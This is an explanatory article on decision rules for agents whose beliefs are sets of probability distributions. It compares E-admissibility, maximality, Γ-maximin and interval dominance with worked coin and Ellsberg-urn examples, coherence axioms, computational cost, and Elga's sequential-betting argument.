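# Decision rules for imprecise probabilities and their use for AI agents

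## What is a credal set, and which options does each rule allow?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. In the standard version, the agent has a single probability for every event that matters. Decision rules for imprecise probabilities instead apply when the agent's evidence leaves a range of probabilities open. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have worked on such rules since about 1950, and computer scientists use them in programs that plan or classify on incomplete information.

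In the standard theory, a utility measures how much the agent values an outcome, and a probability, between 0 and 1, measures how likely the agent takes an event to be. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent should choose an option with the highest expected utility. Suppose a bet yields 4 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that gives heads a probability of 0.5 values the bet at 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. It should keep the bet if offered a sure 1.9 units instead, but trade it for a sure 2.1.

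All of this assumes that the agent has a probability for heads, but evidence does not always supply one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) contrasts a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with one that nobody has ever tossed and whose weighting is unknown. The agent could assign 0.5 to heads for both by symmetry, but 0.5 would not reflect the difference in evidence. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, a man on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. Here the agent cannot even use symmetry to assign a probability to the next item being toothpaste.

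Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference in evidence shows up in how the agent would learn. One toss would shift the 0.5 for the untested coin a good deal and the 0.5 for the tested coin hardly at all. That is correct, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer a bet on the tested coin today, and many people do prefer that bet.

The philosopher Isaac Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, distinguished two reasons an agent might not state a single probability. Levi called the agent's state imprecise if it is committed to one probability but cannot work out what it is, and indeterminate if it knows its own beliefs perfectly but chooses to leave more than one distribution open. He thought that only the second state calls for a new theory of choice. Most other writers use "imprecise" for both.

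### Credal sets

A credal set is the set of probability distributions that represents such an agent's beliefs. It is often pictured as a committee in which each member holds one distribution and the committee as a whole represents the agent's beliefs. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares the rules using a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. The credal set for this coin contains one distribution for every chance of heads in that range. It is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member, and closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, here the values 0.28 and 0.70.

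Each distribution in the set gives an option its own expected utility. The smallest of these values is the option's lower expectation and the largest is its upper expectation. For the coin they are easy to find, because expected utility moves in a straight line as the chance of heads rises, so the extremes lie at the two ends of the range. An option that pays h on heads and t on tails has the lower expectation

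min(0.28h + 0.72t, 0.70h + 0.30t),

and the upper expectation has max in place of min. The bet that pays 4 on heads runs from 1.12 to 2.80.

The statistician Peter Walley interpreted these numbers as prices. The agent is willing to buy the bet at any price below 1.12 and to sell it at any price above 2.80. Between those prices, it is not committed to doing either. With a single distribution the two prices coincide, so at least one side of any bet looks acceptable at any odds. If the credal set instead contains every distribution, the lower expectation is the bet's worst payoff.

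Because a credal set is a set of distributions, it can capture relationships between probabilities that a list of intervals leaves out. Daniel Ellsberg's urn, for example, holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The probabilities of black and yellow can each be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, but they always add up to 2/3. The credal set includes this constraint, so a bet on "black or yellow" has a sharp probability of 2/3 even though neither colour does.

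### Having no preference is not the same as being indifferent

One bet pays 4 on heads and another pays 4 on tails. If the chance of heads is p, the expected payoff of the heads bet minus that of the tails bet is 8p − 4, which ranges from −1.76 to 1.60 across the credal set. The heads bet has the higher expected payoff under some distributions in the set, and the tails bet does under others. The agent therefore prefers neither bet, but it does not regard them as equally good.

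Adding 0.1 to both payoffs of the bet on heads shows the difference between the two agents. The agent with the single probability 0.5 was indifferent before and now prefers heads. For the agent with the credal set, the advantage of heads now ranges from −1.66 to 1.70, so it still has no preference. Heads would be better under every distribution only if the bonus exceeded 1.76. Options like these, where a small improvement to one doesn't create a preference, are called incomparable. The same thing happens with values. Someone torn between the army and the priesthood usually remains torn after the army offers slightly better pay.

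The improvement test can distinguish indifference from incomparability by an agent's behaviour. An indifferent agent will always take the sweetened option, whereas an agent for whom the options are incomparable may still take the other one. This is a reply to some economists' objection that an agent must pick something, and that whatever it picks is what it (weakly) prefers.

### The four rules

When options are incomparable, "maximise expected utility" no longer determines which option to choose. In what follows, K denotes the credal set, Eₚ(A) the expected utility of option A under distribution p, and L(A) and U(A) the lower and upper expectations of A.

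**E-admissibility.** Levi held in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974) and *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) that an agent may choose an option A only if it maximises expected utility for at least one distribution p in the credal set K. Formally, some p in K satisfies Eₚ(A) ≥ Eₚ(B) for every available option B.

**Maximality**, the rule in Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, permits an option unless some alternative has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. So A is permitted if, for every alternative B, there is some p in K with Eₚ(A) ≥ Eₚ(B). This is more permissive than Levi's rule because p can be different for each B, whereas Levi's rule requires a single p under which A has at least as high an expected utility as every alternative.

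**Γ-maximin** picks the option A with the highest lower expectation, so L(A) ≥ L(B) for every B. The idea goes back to statisticians of the 1950s, and the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for it in 1989. The agent chooses as if an opponent will see its choice and then pick the least favourable distribution in K.

**Interval dominance** rules out an option only if its upper expectation is below another option's lower expectation. In symbols, it allows A if U(A) ≥ L(B) for every B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) traces the rule to Frederic Schick in 1979 and Henry Kyburg in 1983. Later writers used it in statistics, including Marco Zaffalon and colleagues in their 2003 work on diagnosing dementia from incomplete data.

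There is also an optimistic counterpart of Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax, which picks the option with the highest upper expectation.

### Six options on one coin

Troffaes gives the agent six options on the coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Rules that permit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
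| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | maximality, Γ-maximin, interval dominance |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.932 | 2.78 | interval dominance |

No option is worse than another on both heads and tails, so plain dominance removes no options. Γ-maximin selects option 5, which has the highest lower expectation in the table (2.35), while Γ-maximax selects option 2. Every rule excludes option 4, because its upper expectation of 2.30 is below the guaranteed 2.35 from option 5.

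An option is E-admissible if it is best at some chance of heads in the range. Option 2 is best below 0.4, option 3 between 0.4 and 2/3, and option 1 above 2/3, with ties at 0.4 and 2/3. These three are therefore the E-admissible options. The calculation also shows the problem with picking one number in the range and maximising. Option 2 is best at 0.39 and option 3 at 0.41, but the evidence gives no reason to pick either figure.

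The rules disagree about options 5 and 6. Neither is ever the best choice. Option 5 always has a utility of 2.35, while the best of the other options has an expected utility of at least 2.4 whatever the chance of heads. But option 3 beats option 5 only when the chance of heads is above 0.35, and option 2 does so only when it is below 0.4125. No single option beats option 5 across the whole range, so maximality keeps it.

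If p is the chance of heads, option 1 leads option 6 by 0.3 − 0.4p, which lies between 0.02 and 0.188 over the whole credal set. Maximality therefore rejects option 6. Interval dominance keeps it because that rule compares option 6 at its best with other options at their worst, even when this means using two different chances of heads for the same coin. The intervals for options 1 and 6 overlap almost completely, so they don't show that option 1 is always ahead. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, illustrate the same failure with an event whose probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Saving some computation seems to be the only reason to keep option 6 when option 1 is available.

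### How the permitted sets fit together

The pattern in the table holds for all closed credal sets. Every E-admissible option is maximal, because if A is best under some p, no option beats it under every distribution. Every maximal option survives interval dominance, because if U(A) < L(B), then B beats A under every distribution. Every Γ-maximin option is maximal, because an option that beat it under every distribution would have a higher lower expectation. A Γ-maximin option need not be E-admissible, as option 5 shows. Every Γ-maximax option is E-admissible, because an option with the highest upper expectation is best under the distribution where it reaches that value.

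Better evidence affects the rules differently. Suppose the agent learns enough to narrow the chance of heads to between 0.45 and 0.60. Option 3 now has a lower expectation of 2.45, which is above the upper expectation of every other option, so all four rules allow only option 3. E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance already allowed option 3 along with others, and Troffaes notes that a smaller credal set can never add to the options they allow. Γ-maximin usually allows only one option however little the agent knows, and here the new evidence replaces that option with one the rule previously excluded.

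E-admissibility and maximality agree whenever there are only two options. Walley proved that they also agree when the credal set is closed and the option set is convex, meaning that the agent can choose any mixture of its options (a lottery over them with known probabilities). In the coin example, a mixture that selects option 2 with probability 20% and option 3 with probability 80% has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on heads and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 on tails. This beats option 5 under every distribution, so once the mixture is available, maximality rules out option 5, as E-admissibility already does. No mixture can beat an E-admissible option under every distribution, because under the distribution where that option is best, the mixture's expected utility is an average of expected utilities that are no higher.

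If the credal set is not closed, an option can be maximal without being E-admissible, even when all mixtures are allowed. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, gives an example with three states of the world and the options f₁ = (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), f₂ = (1, 0, 0) and g = (−1.8, 1.2, 0.2). Under the distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), all three have expected utility 0.2. The credal set comes arbitrarily close to that distribution but excludes it, along with part of the edge on which it lies. Option g is then not best under any distribution in the set, so it is not E-admissible, but it is maximal because no single mixture of f₁ and f₂ beats it throughout the set. Without closure, Γ-maximin can also allow an option that is worse than another under every distribution in the set. For example, if the chance of a state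 can be anything above 0.4 up to 0.75, a bet paying 1 in that state is always worth more than a sure 0.4, but both have the same lower expectation.

An agent that can choose among options by rolling a die has no reason to choose option 5, and if its credal set is closed, Levi's and Walley's rules allow it the same options. Walley thought it reasonable to assume that such mixtures are available. Levi thought they were available only in exceptional cases, and pointed out that if they always were, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options.

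Levi also gave an argument against maximality that does not depend on mixtures. Let the chance of a state H be anything from 0 to 1, and let the agent choose between doing nothing, which pays 0, and two gambles. The first gamble pays 55 if H holds and −45 otherwise, and the second has those payoffs reversed. Doing nothing is never best, because it matches or beats the first gamble only if the chance of H is at most 0.45, and the second only if the chance is at least 0.55. If every gamble payoff is lowered by 10, to 45 and −55, doing nothing is best whenever the chance is between 0.45 and 0.55. E-admissibility therefore excludes doing nothing in the first case and permits it in the second. Maximality permits all three options in both cases, because it excludes an option only if some other option beats it at every chance of H, regardless of how much the options win or lose by at particular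 chances. This is a strong point against maximality if one accepts that a choice should be best under some distribution the agent takes seriously, but not if one requires only that no alternative be clearly better.

In *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin propose an intermediate criterion that lets the user set how far a maximal option may depart from E-admissibility.

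### What the rules cost to compute

When finitely many linear constraints define the credal set, finding a lower or upper expectation means solving a linear program, that is, minimizing or maximizing a linear expression under those constraints. Standard software handles this well. The rules differ in how many linear programs they need for n options.

With n options, Γ-maximin requires computing n lower expectations, one for each option. Interval dominance requires at most 2n − 1 expectations, because we can find the Γ-maximin option first and then compare its lower expectation with the upper expectations of the other options. Maximality compares options in pairs and can require n² − n expectations. For the six options in the coin example, these formulas give 6, 11 and 30.

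Finding the E-admissible options takes n programs, one for each option, although it can't be done by comparing pairs. Each program checks whether the credal set contains a distribution under which that option does at least as well as every other. The programs are somewhat larger, because each needs an extra constraint for every rival option. Kikuti and colleagues credit the idea to Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli, and note that it went unused until two groups rediscovered it independently. If the agent may also choose mixtures, the method that Troffaes describes can require as many as n! programs, which is 720 for six options, though it usually requires far fewer.

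Even those who reject interval dominance as a standard of choice can run it first to shorten the list of options with little computation, because it never removes a maximal or E-admissible option. The counts measure effort well only if each program is easy to solve. Assuming that variables are independent introduces products of unknown probabilities, which may make even a single program hard to solve.

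### Levi's second step

E-admissibility often allows several options, and Levi let the agent use a further criterion to choose among them. A natural one is security, under which the agent chooses the E-admissible option with the highest lower expectation. In the coin example, the E-admissible options are 1, 2 and 3, with lower expectations of 1.12, 1.20 and 2.28, so the agent chooses option 3.

Security can also mean the worst possible payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Levi's last step this way, after an intermediate step that favours options which keep other E-admissible options open. In the coin example, the worst payoffs are 0, 0 and 2, so the rule again selects option 3. In Levi's own account the security step is optional, and an agent with other secondary aims could use those instead. The agent's beliefs determine only which options are E-admissible. Security is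 a separate aim the agent may have, so applying it does not imply pessimism about the coin.

Walley also allowed security as a tie-breaker, but among the maximal options. Every Γ-maximin option is maximal, so this selects option 5, as Γ-maximin does over the full list. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin went further and required choosing an option with the highest lower expectation. In this example, the lower expectation is 2.35 for option 5 and 2.28 for Levi's choice. Levi rejects option 5 because it is not the best choice under any distribution in the credal set.

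## Which standards of coherence does each rule keep, and which does it break?

Decision theorists use the word "coherence" for several standards. One is that an agent should never want a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. A stricter one is that its preferences satisfy the axioms behind expected utility, namely completeness, transitivity and independence. A third requires the agent's choices from different menus (lists of options) to be consistent with one another. An agent that maximises expected utility under one distribution meets all three. An agent with a credal set may meet only some of them, depending on its decision rule.

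### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose whatever happens. Schervish and colleagues make "acceptable" precise by calling a bet favourable if the rule permits only taking the bet when the agent could instead decline it and receive 0. They prove that under Γ-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility, no finite collection of favourable bets adds up to a sure loss.

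Suppose, for contradiction, that some favourable bets add up to a loss in every state, and take any distribution p in the credal set. The expected value of the total under p is a weighted average of losses, so it is negative. It is also the sum of the bets' expected values, so at least one bet f has Eₚ(f) < 0. Not betting does better than f under p, so maximality and E-admissibility permit not betting. Γ-maximin requires not betting, because the lower expectation of f is below 0. So f is not favourable under any of the three rules, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies to interval dominance, which excludes not betting only when the lower expectation of f is above 0.

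Γ-maximax fails this test. In the coin example, option 1 pays 4 on heads and option 2 pays 4 on tails. Their upper expectations are 2.80 and 2.88, so an agent that used Γ-maximax would pay 2.5 for each. It would then have paid 5 in total and would receive 4 whichever way the coin landed.

The result depends on the bets being favourable, not merely permitted. At a price of 2.5, E-admissibility and maximality permit but do not require the agent to buy each bet when it is offered alone. An agent that bought both would lose 1. Γ-maximin rules out both bets at that price. If the two bets are offered as a package, all four rules exclude it because it is a certain loss.

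### Completeness and independence

Γ-maximin ranks options by a single number, their lower expectation, so its preferences are complete (the agent can rank any two options) and transitive (if it ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C). The other three rules keep transitivity for strict preferences but give up completeness. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks completeness is the wrong ideal, not just one that people find hard to reach, because an agent whose preferences satisfy all the axioms has a definite probability for every hypothesis, even when its evidence is too thin to support one.

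Independence is the axiom that mixing each of two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers. Seamus Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, explains its appeal with a die roll that decides whether the agent gets the option it chose or the third option. The agent's choice matters only if the roll gives it the option it chose, so it should choose as if that were going to happen.

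Γ-maximin breaks this axiom. Option 1 pays 4 on heads and has a lower expectation of 1.12. Option 2 pays 4 on tails and has a lower expectation of 1.20, so the agent prefers it. Mixing option 2 half and half with itself leaves it at 1.20. Mixing option 1 half and half with option 2 gives an expected payoff of 2 on both heads and tails, so the mixture is worth 2 whatever the chance of heads, and the preference reverses. It reverses because option 1 does worst when the chance of heads is 0.28 and option 2 does worst when it is 0.70, so each option hedges against the other's worst case. A sure amount provides no such hedge, and mixing both options with it never reverses a Γ-maximin preference.

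### The Ellsberg urn

The usual defence of Γ-maximin starts from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. Each bet in the table pays 1 if it wins.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

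Many people prefer "red" to "black" and also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single distribution makes both choices best. The first choice requires red to be more probable than black, while the second requires the opposite, since yellow adds the same probability to both options.

Γ-maximin recommends these choices, because the minimum expected values are 1/3 against 0 in one pair and 2/3 against 1/3 in the other. The choices break independence, which requires a preference for "red" over "black" to survive mixing each half-and-half with a bet on yellow. Those mixtures are equivalent to half of "red or yellow" and half of "black or yellow", so the preference should carry over to the second pair. A defender of Γ-maximin can say that the reversal follows the evidence, since adding yellow to black turns a bet with unknown odds into one with known odds, and adding yellow to red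 does the opposite.

The permissive rules (E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance) instead allow either bet in both pairs. If b is the probability of black, the probability of winning with "red" minus that of winning with "black" is 1/3 − b, and the difference between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" is the same. It ranges from −1/3 to 1/3, so each bet is better under some distributions. These rules therefore allow both the common pattern and its opposite, and cannot explain why people favour known odds. Levi's second step can, if the agent uses the lower expectation to choose among E-admissible bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Katie Steele argues that this kind of defence needs beliefs that are indeterminate in Levi's sense. An agent that has one probability but cannot work out what it is should still make choices that fit some single distribution,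 which the Ellsberg choices do not.

The Ellsberg choices are fairly weak evidence about rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer than people usually assume. It also cites Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, who suggest that people avoid unknown odds because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage. A model with single probabilities can accommodate that suspicion. The economist Klaus Nehring argues in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009) that once incomplete preferences are acceptable, we don't need to relax independence to accommodate unknown odds. That seems right if the aim is only to permit the Ellsberg choices. The permissive rules won't satisfy someone who thinks that reason requires those choices.

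### Why interval dominance breaks independence

Maximality and E-admissibility keep independence because mixing each of two options with the same third option only shrinks the difference between their expected utilities. If A has higher expected utility than B under every distribution, the mixture with A also has higher expected utility than the mixture with B under every distribution.

Interval dominance compares the options' ranges, not their difference at each chance of heads, so it can lose a preference when both options are mixed with a third. It ranks option 5 above option 4, because option 5 is worth 2.35 and option 4 at most 2.30. If each is mixed half and half with option 1, the mixture with option 5 ranges from 1.735 to 2.575 and the mixture with option 4 from 1.71 to 2.025. These ranges overlap, so the rule no longer excludes the mixture with option 4, even though it is worse by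 at least 0.025 at every chance of heads. The Ellsberg-style defence of Γ-maximin is not available here, because the preference disappears through the same mismatched comparison that kept the rule from excluding option 6.

### Choosing from different menus

Bradley describes a diner who picks chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, hears that the fish has run out, and switches to steak. This breaks contraction consistency (the economist Amartya Sen's "property alpha"), the condition that removing other options never makes a permitted option impermissible. All four rules satisfy this condition. For example, an option that is best under some distribution is still best under that distribution when other options are removed.

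Levi's second step can break it, as Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out. Suppose the agent chooses between option 3 (3 on heads, 2 on tails) and option 5. Both are E-admissible, and option 5 has the higher lower expectation, so the agent takes option 5. If option 2 becomes available, option 5 is no longer E-admissible, and the agent takes option 3. Adding option 2, which the agent does not choose, has reversed its choice between options 3 and 5. Bradley counts this against Levi's combination of rules.

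A stronger condition, which Bradley calls all-or-nothing, requires that if adding options makes one previously permitted option impermissible, it makes all of them impermissible. Γ-maximin satisfies this condition because it ranks options on a single scale, so tied options stay tied when others are added. The other three rules violate it. They permit both options from a menu of 2 and 4, but adding option 5 rules out option 4 and leaves option 2 permitted. Bradley does not regard this as a fault. One racing car may be faster and another more manoeuvrable, and a change in the field can hurt one without hurting the other.

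For the same reason, a rule can permit two options without permitting every way of choosing between them. In the coin example, E-admissibility permits options 1 and 2. But if a fair coin toss between them were also an option, both E-admissibility and maximality would reject it, because the toss is worth exactly 2 and option 3 is worth at least 2.28 under every distribution.

### The dispute between E-admissibility and maximality

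E-admissibility and maximality differ on a menu of options 2, 3 and 5. Options 2 and 3 each beat option 5 at only some chances of heads, so E-admissibility permits option 5 against either one alone. But at every chance of heads, at least one of them beats option 5, so E-admissibility excludes it when all three are on the menu. Maximality still permits it because it compares options only in pairs. Jansen and colleagues therefore call maximality a local criterion and E-admissibility a global one.

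E-admissibility breaks union consistency (Sen's property gamma), which says that an option permitted in each of two menus is also permitted in the menu that combines them. Bradley defends maximality largely because it satisfies this property. If a diner would accept steak when the alternative is fish and also when it is chicken, it seems odd to refuse steak when all three are on the menu.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane argue the other side in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, using a theorem that the economist David Pearce proved in 1984. By this theorem, if an option is not best under any distribution, some mixture of the options on the menu has a higher expected payoff than that option in every state. The proof uses a game in which a player picks a mixture of options, an opponent picks a distribution over states, and the player receives the mixture's expected advantage over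 the never-best option. A player who sees the opponent's distribution before choosing can always gain, because some option beats the never-best one under each distribution. By the minimax theorem of game theory, a player who can use mixtures does just as well by choosing first. So one mixture must gain against every distribution, including those that make a single state certain.

One mixture of options 2 and 3 is worth 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, which is more than option 5 is worth on either side. Seidenfeld and colleagues compare this result to the standard behind Dutch books, that an agent should not accept less than it could have had in every state. Troffaes also takes the mixture as a reason to doubt that option 5 is a good choice.

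The argument relies on a condition called mixing: if an option is impermissible once all mixtures are on the menu, it is impermissible without them too. E-admissibility satisfies mixing, and the other three rules break it by permitting option 5 from the original six. Bradley is not persuaded, and asks why an option's being impermissible on a larger menu should matter to an agent that has only the smaller one. Nehring would answer that the larger menu is always available, because an agent can randomise internally. If Nehring is right, maximality also rejects option 5 and the disagreement over this example disappears. Otherwise, an agent that takes option 5 has not passed up a sure 2.4, because its menu did not include one. Pearce's theorem is therefore not enough by itself to choose between the rules.

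Seidenfeld and colleagues give another example that does not depend on whether mixtures are available. One medical expert puts the chance that a patient has an allergy at 0.4 and the chance of sun at 0.2. A second expert puts them at 0.6 and 0.8. Both think the weather has nothing to do with the allergy. Treatment T₁ is worth 1 if the patient has no allergy, and T₂ is worth 1 if the patient has one. A third plan, T₃, uses T₁ if it is cloudy and T₂ if it is sunny, and is worth the same as the treatment used, minus 0.01.

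| | T₁ | T₂ | T₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Expert 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Average of the two distributions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

If the credal set contains just the two experts' distributions, E-admissibility rejects T₃, because neither expert thinks it best. Maximality permits it, because neither T₁, T₂ nor any mixture of them is better than T₃ according to both experts. So maximality lets the agent pay for information that both experts consider irrelevant. This is a better argument for E-admissibility than the one from mixtures, but it works only if the credal set is not convex. Levi and Walley both required convexity, and a convex set would include the average of the two distributions. Under that average, the allergy and the weather are correlated and T₃ is best, so E-admissibility permits it too.

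Bradley also points out that E-admissibility shares maximality's most obvious weakness, which is that it permits too much. Suppose a coin's bias is completely unknown. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. A second pays a penny whatever happens, plus £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. The first bet looks far better, but maximality and E-admissibility both permit the second, because it is a penny ahead if the coin cannot land heads. Γ-maximin even requires the second bet, since its worst case is a penny and the first bet's is nothing. Bradley concludes that maximality should be used only to rule options out, since an option it permits may still be a poor choice.

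Like Levi's own argument against maximality, the case for union consistency depends heavily on whether a choice must be best under some distribution. If it must, union consistency is much less appealing, because an agent can have good reason to reject option 5 from the menu of three but not from either pair.

### When an agent tries to narrow its choice further

Both rules often leave several options, and an agent might want to choose among them even-handedly. Nehring shows that choosing this way creates a conflict between independence and menu consistency. Suppose there are three states, the credal set contains every distribution, and the agent can mix its options. Let f yield 0 in every state, and let g yield 3 in state 1 and −2 in the other two.

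One menu also offers two gambles that are like g, except that one wins in state 2 and the other in state 3. The agent has no reason to favour any of the three gambles over the others, and an equal mixture of them pays −1/3 in every state, so an even-handed agent chooses f.

On another menu, the agent has f, g and a gamble that pays 5 in state 1 and −5 otherwise. Independence implies that subtracting the same gamble from every option leaves the choice unchanged. Subtracting g gives (−3, 2, 2), (0, 0, 0) and (2, −3, −3). The first and third gambles are mirror images if "state 1" and "not state 1" are treated alike, and an equal mixture of them pays −1/2 in every state. The agent should therefore take the zero gamble, which corresponds to g, even though it chose f on the earlier menu when g was available.

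Nehring gives up menu consistency. He thinks it applies to judgments about which option is best, and that an agent that has run out of such judgments is only deciding which choice it can best support from the menu in front of it. He also shows that keeping menu consistency and giving up independence leads to a version of Γ-maximin. E-admissibility and maximality avoid the conflict because they permit all of these options on both menus. A critic could also object to treating "state 1" and "not state 1" alike when the other menu treated three states alike. Nehring replies that a completely ignorant agent has no grounds for thinking either event more likely, however finely someone divides them.

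### What the axioms establish

The table lists which conditions each rule satisfies for closed, convex credal sets and finite menus.

| Condition | Γ-maximin | Maximality | E-admissibility | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Dutch book from favourable bets | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Completeness | keeps | breaks | breaks | breaks |
| Transitivity of strict preference | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
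| Independence | breaks | keeps | keeps | breaks |
| Contraction consistency | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Union consistency | keeps | keeps | breaks | keeps |
| All-or-nothing | keeps | breaks | breaks | breaks |
| Mixing | breaks | breaks | keeps | breaks |

Several theorems instead start with conditions and derive a rule from them. Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theorem keeps completeness and transitivity but requires independence only for mixtures with sure amounts. It also requires that an agent indifferent between two options never consider a mixture of them worse than either. Together with technical conditions, these axioms hold exactly when the agent ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of distributions.

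Nehring warns against reading that set as the agent's beliefs. In the coin example, an agent might think the chance of heads could be anything from 0.07 to 0.91, and value each option at three quarters of its lower expectation plus one quarter of its upper expectation. It then evaluates a bet that does better on heads as if the chance of heads were 0.75 × 0.07 + 0.25 × 0.91 = 0.28, and a bet that does better on tails as if the chance of heads were 0.70. The agent therefore makes the same choices as a Γ-maximin agent whose range is 0.28 to 0.70, even though it is much less certain about the coin and less pessimistic than that agent.

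Seidenfeld and colleagues give axioms for E-admissibility that also cover non-convex credal sets. The axioms combine contraction consistency with a condition that removing rejected options never makes another rejected option admissible, and add independence, mixing, continuity and dominance conditions. Every agent that follows the rule satisfies these axioms. Conversely, an agent that satisfies them acts on a set of pairs, each with a probability distribution and a utility function, but the utility of a prize may vary a little from state to state. Getting a single fixed utility function takes a further assumption.

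De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, avoids this complication by describing options directly by their utilities. He starts from a set of conditions that he calls Archimedean. They include the requirement that adding the same gamble to every option never changes the choice, which Γ-maximin violates. An agent that satisfies these conditions follows E-admissibility for some set of distributions if it also satisfies a version of mixing, and follows maximality if its choices reduce to pairwise comparisons. If both extra conditions hold, it maximises expected utility under a single distribution.

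Given De Bock's basic conditions, an agent that really has more than one distribution must give up either mixing or pairwise comparison. Neither Seidenfeld nor Bradley can remove the other's objection by adjusting a rule. The theorem does not show which condition to give up, and De Bock concedes that one of his basic conditions, a continuity requirement on finite menus, is hard to grasp intuitively.

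## Can a sequence of choices make an agent with these rules lose for certain?

The Dutch book proof covers bets that a rule requires the agent to take. It leaves open what happens when the agent faces several choices in a row and its rule merely permits some of them, or when the agent learns something between choices.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes an agent that is offered two bets in quick succession. Bet A loses 10 if an event happens and wins 15 if it does not. Bet B wins 15 if the event happens and loses 10 if it does not. The agent knows beforehand that both offers are coming and that it will learn nothing about the event in between. Taking both bets pays 5 whether or not the event happens, so an agent that refuses both passes up a sure gain.

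Let the event be heads on the coin whose chance of heads, p, lies between 0.28 and 0.70. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p, and bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10. An agent with a single probability refuses A only if p is at least 0.6 and refuses B only if p is at most 0.4, so it never refuses both. Across the credal set, the expected value of A ranges from −2.5 to 8 and that of B from −3 to 7.5. If the agent considers each bet by itself, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance permit it to refuse A and then refuse B.

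A Γ-maximin agent must refuse either bet when it stands alone, but it takes both if it looks ahead. Once it has taken A, adding B gives it a sure 5, while stopping there leaves it with a bet whose lower expectation is −2.5, so it will take B. If it refuses A, it will refuse B too and end with 0. Its first choice is therefore between 5 and 0. Elga originally listed Γ-maximin among the rules that fail, but withdrew that claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), crediting the correction to Teddy Seidenfeld and to a paper by Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that a Γ-maximin agent takes at least one of the bets however wide its range of probabilities, assuming that it remembers its first choice and is sure that it will go on following the rule.

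An agent that uses one of the permissive rules can still refuse both bets even if it looks ahead. E-admissibility lets the agent take or refuse B whatever it did about A, so the agent cannot predict its second choice. If it thinks it is equally likely to take or refuse B in either case, refusing A is best when the chance of heads is 0.70, and refusing B is best when the chance is 0.28, so E-admissibility allows both refusals. Chandler points out that maximality and interval dominance then allow them too, because they permit everything that E-admissibility permits. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, argues that agents with a range of probabilities will always bet unpredictably, and uses this claim against several replies to Elga. An agent that uses Levi's security step can predict its second choice, and here it takes both bets, as the Γ-maximin agent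 does.

Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent would accept at least one of the two bets. His reason is that refusing both is worse than accepting both whatever happens, and the agent can see this in advance. He gives no further argument to those who still think refusing both is rational, but asks them to imagine an agent that does it. Chandler replies that ordinary dominance reasoning does not establish the premise, because the agent is never offered a choice between "both bets" and "neither bet". If it were, all four rules would exclude "neither". According to Elga, Levi accepted that a rational agent might refuse both, because it need not use the same probability distribution in two separate decisions. That is plausible for decisions made years apart, but much less so for two offers that the agent knows will come close together.

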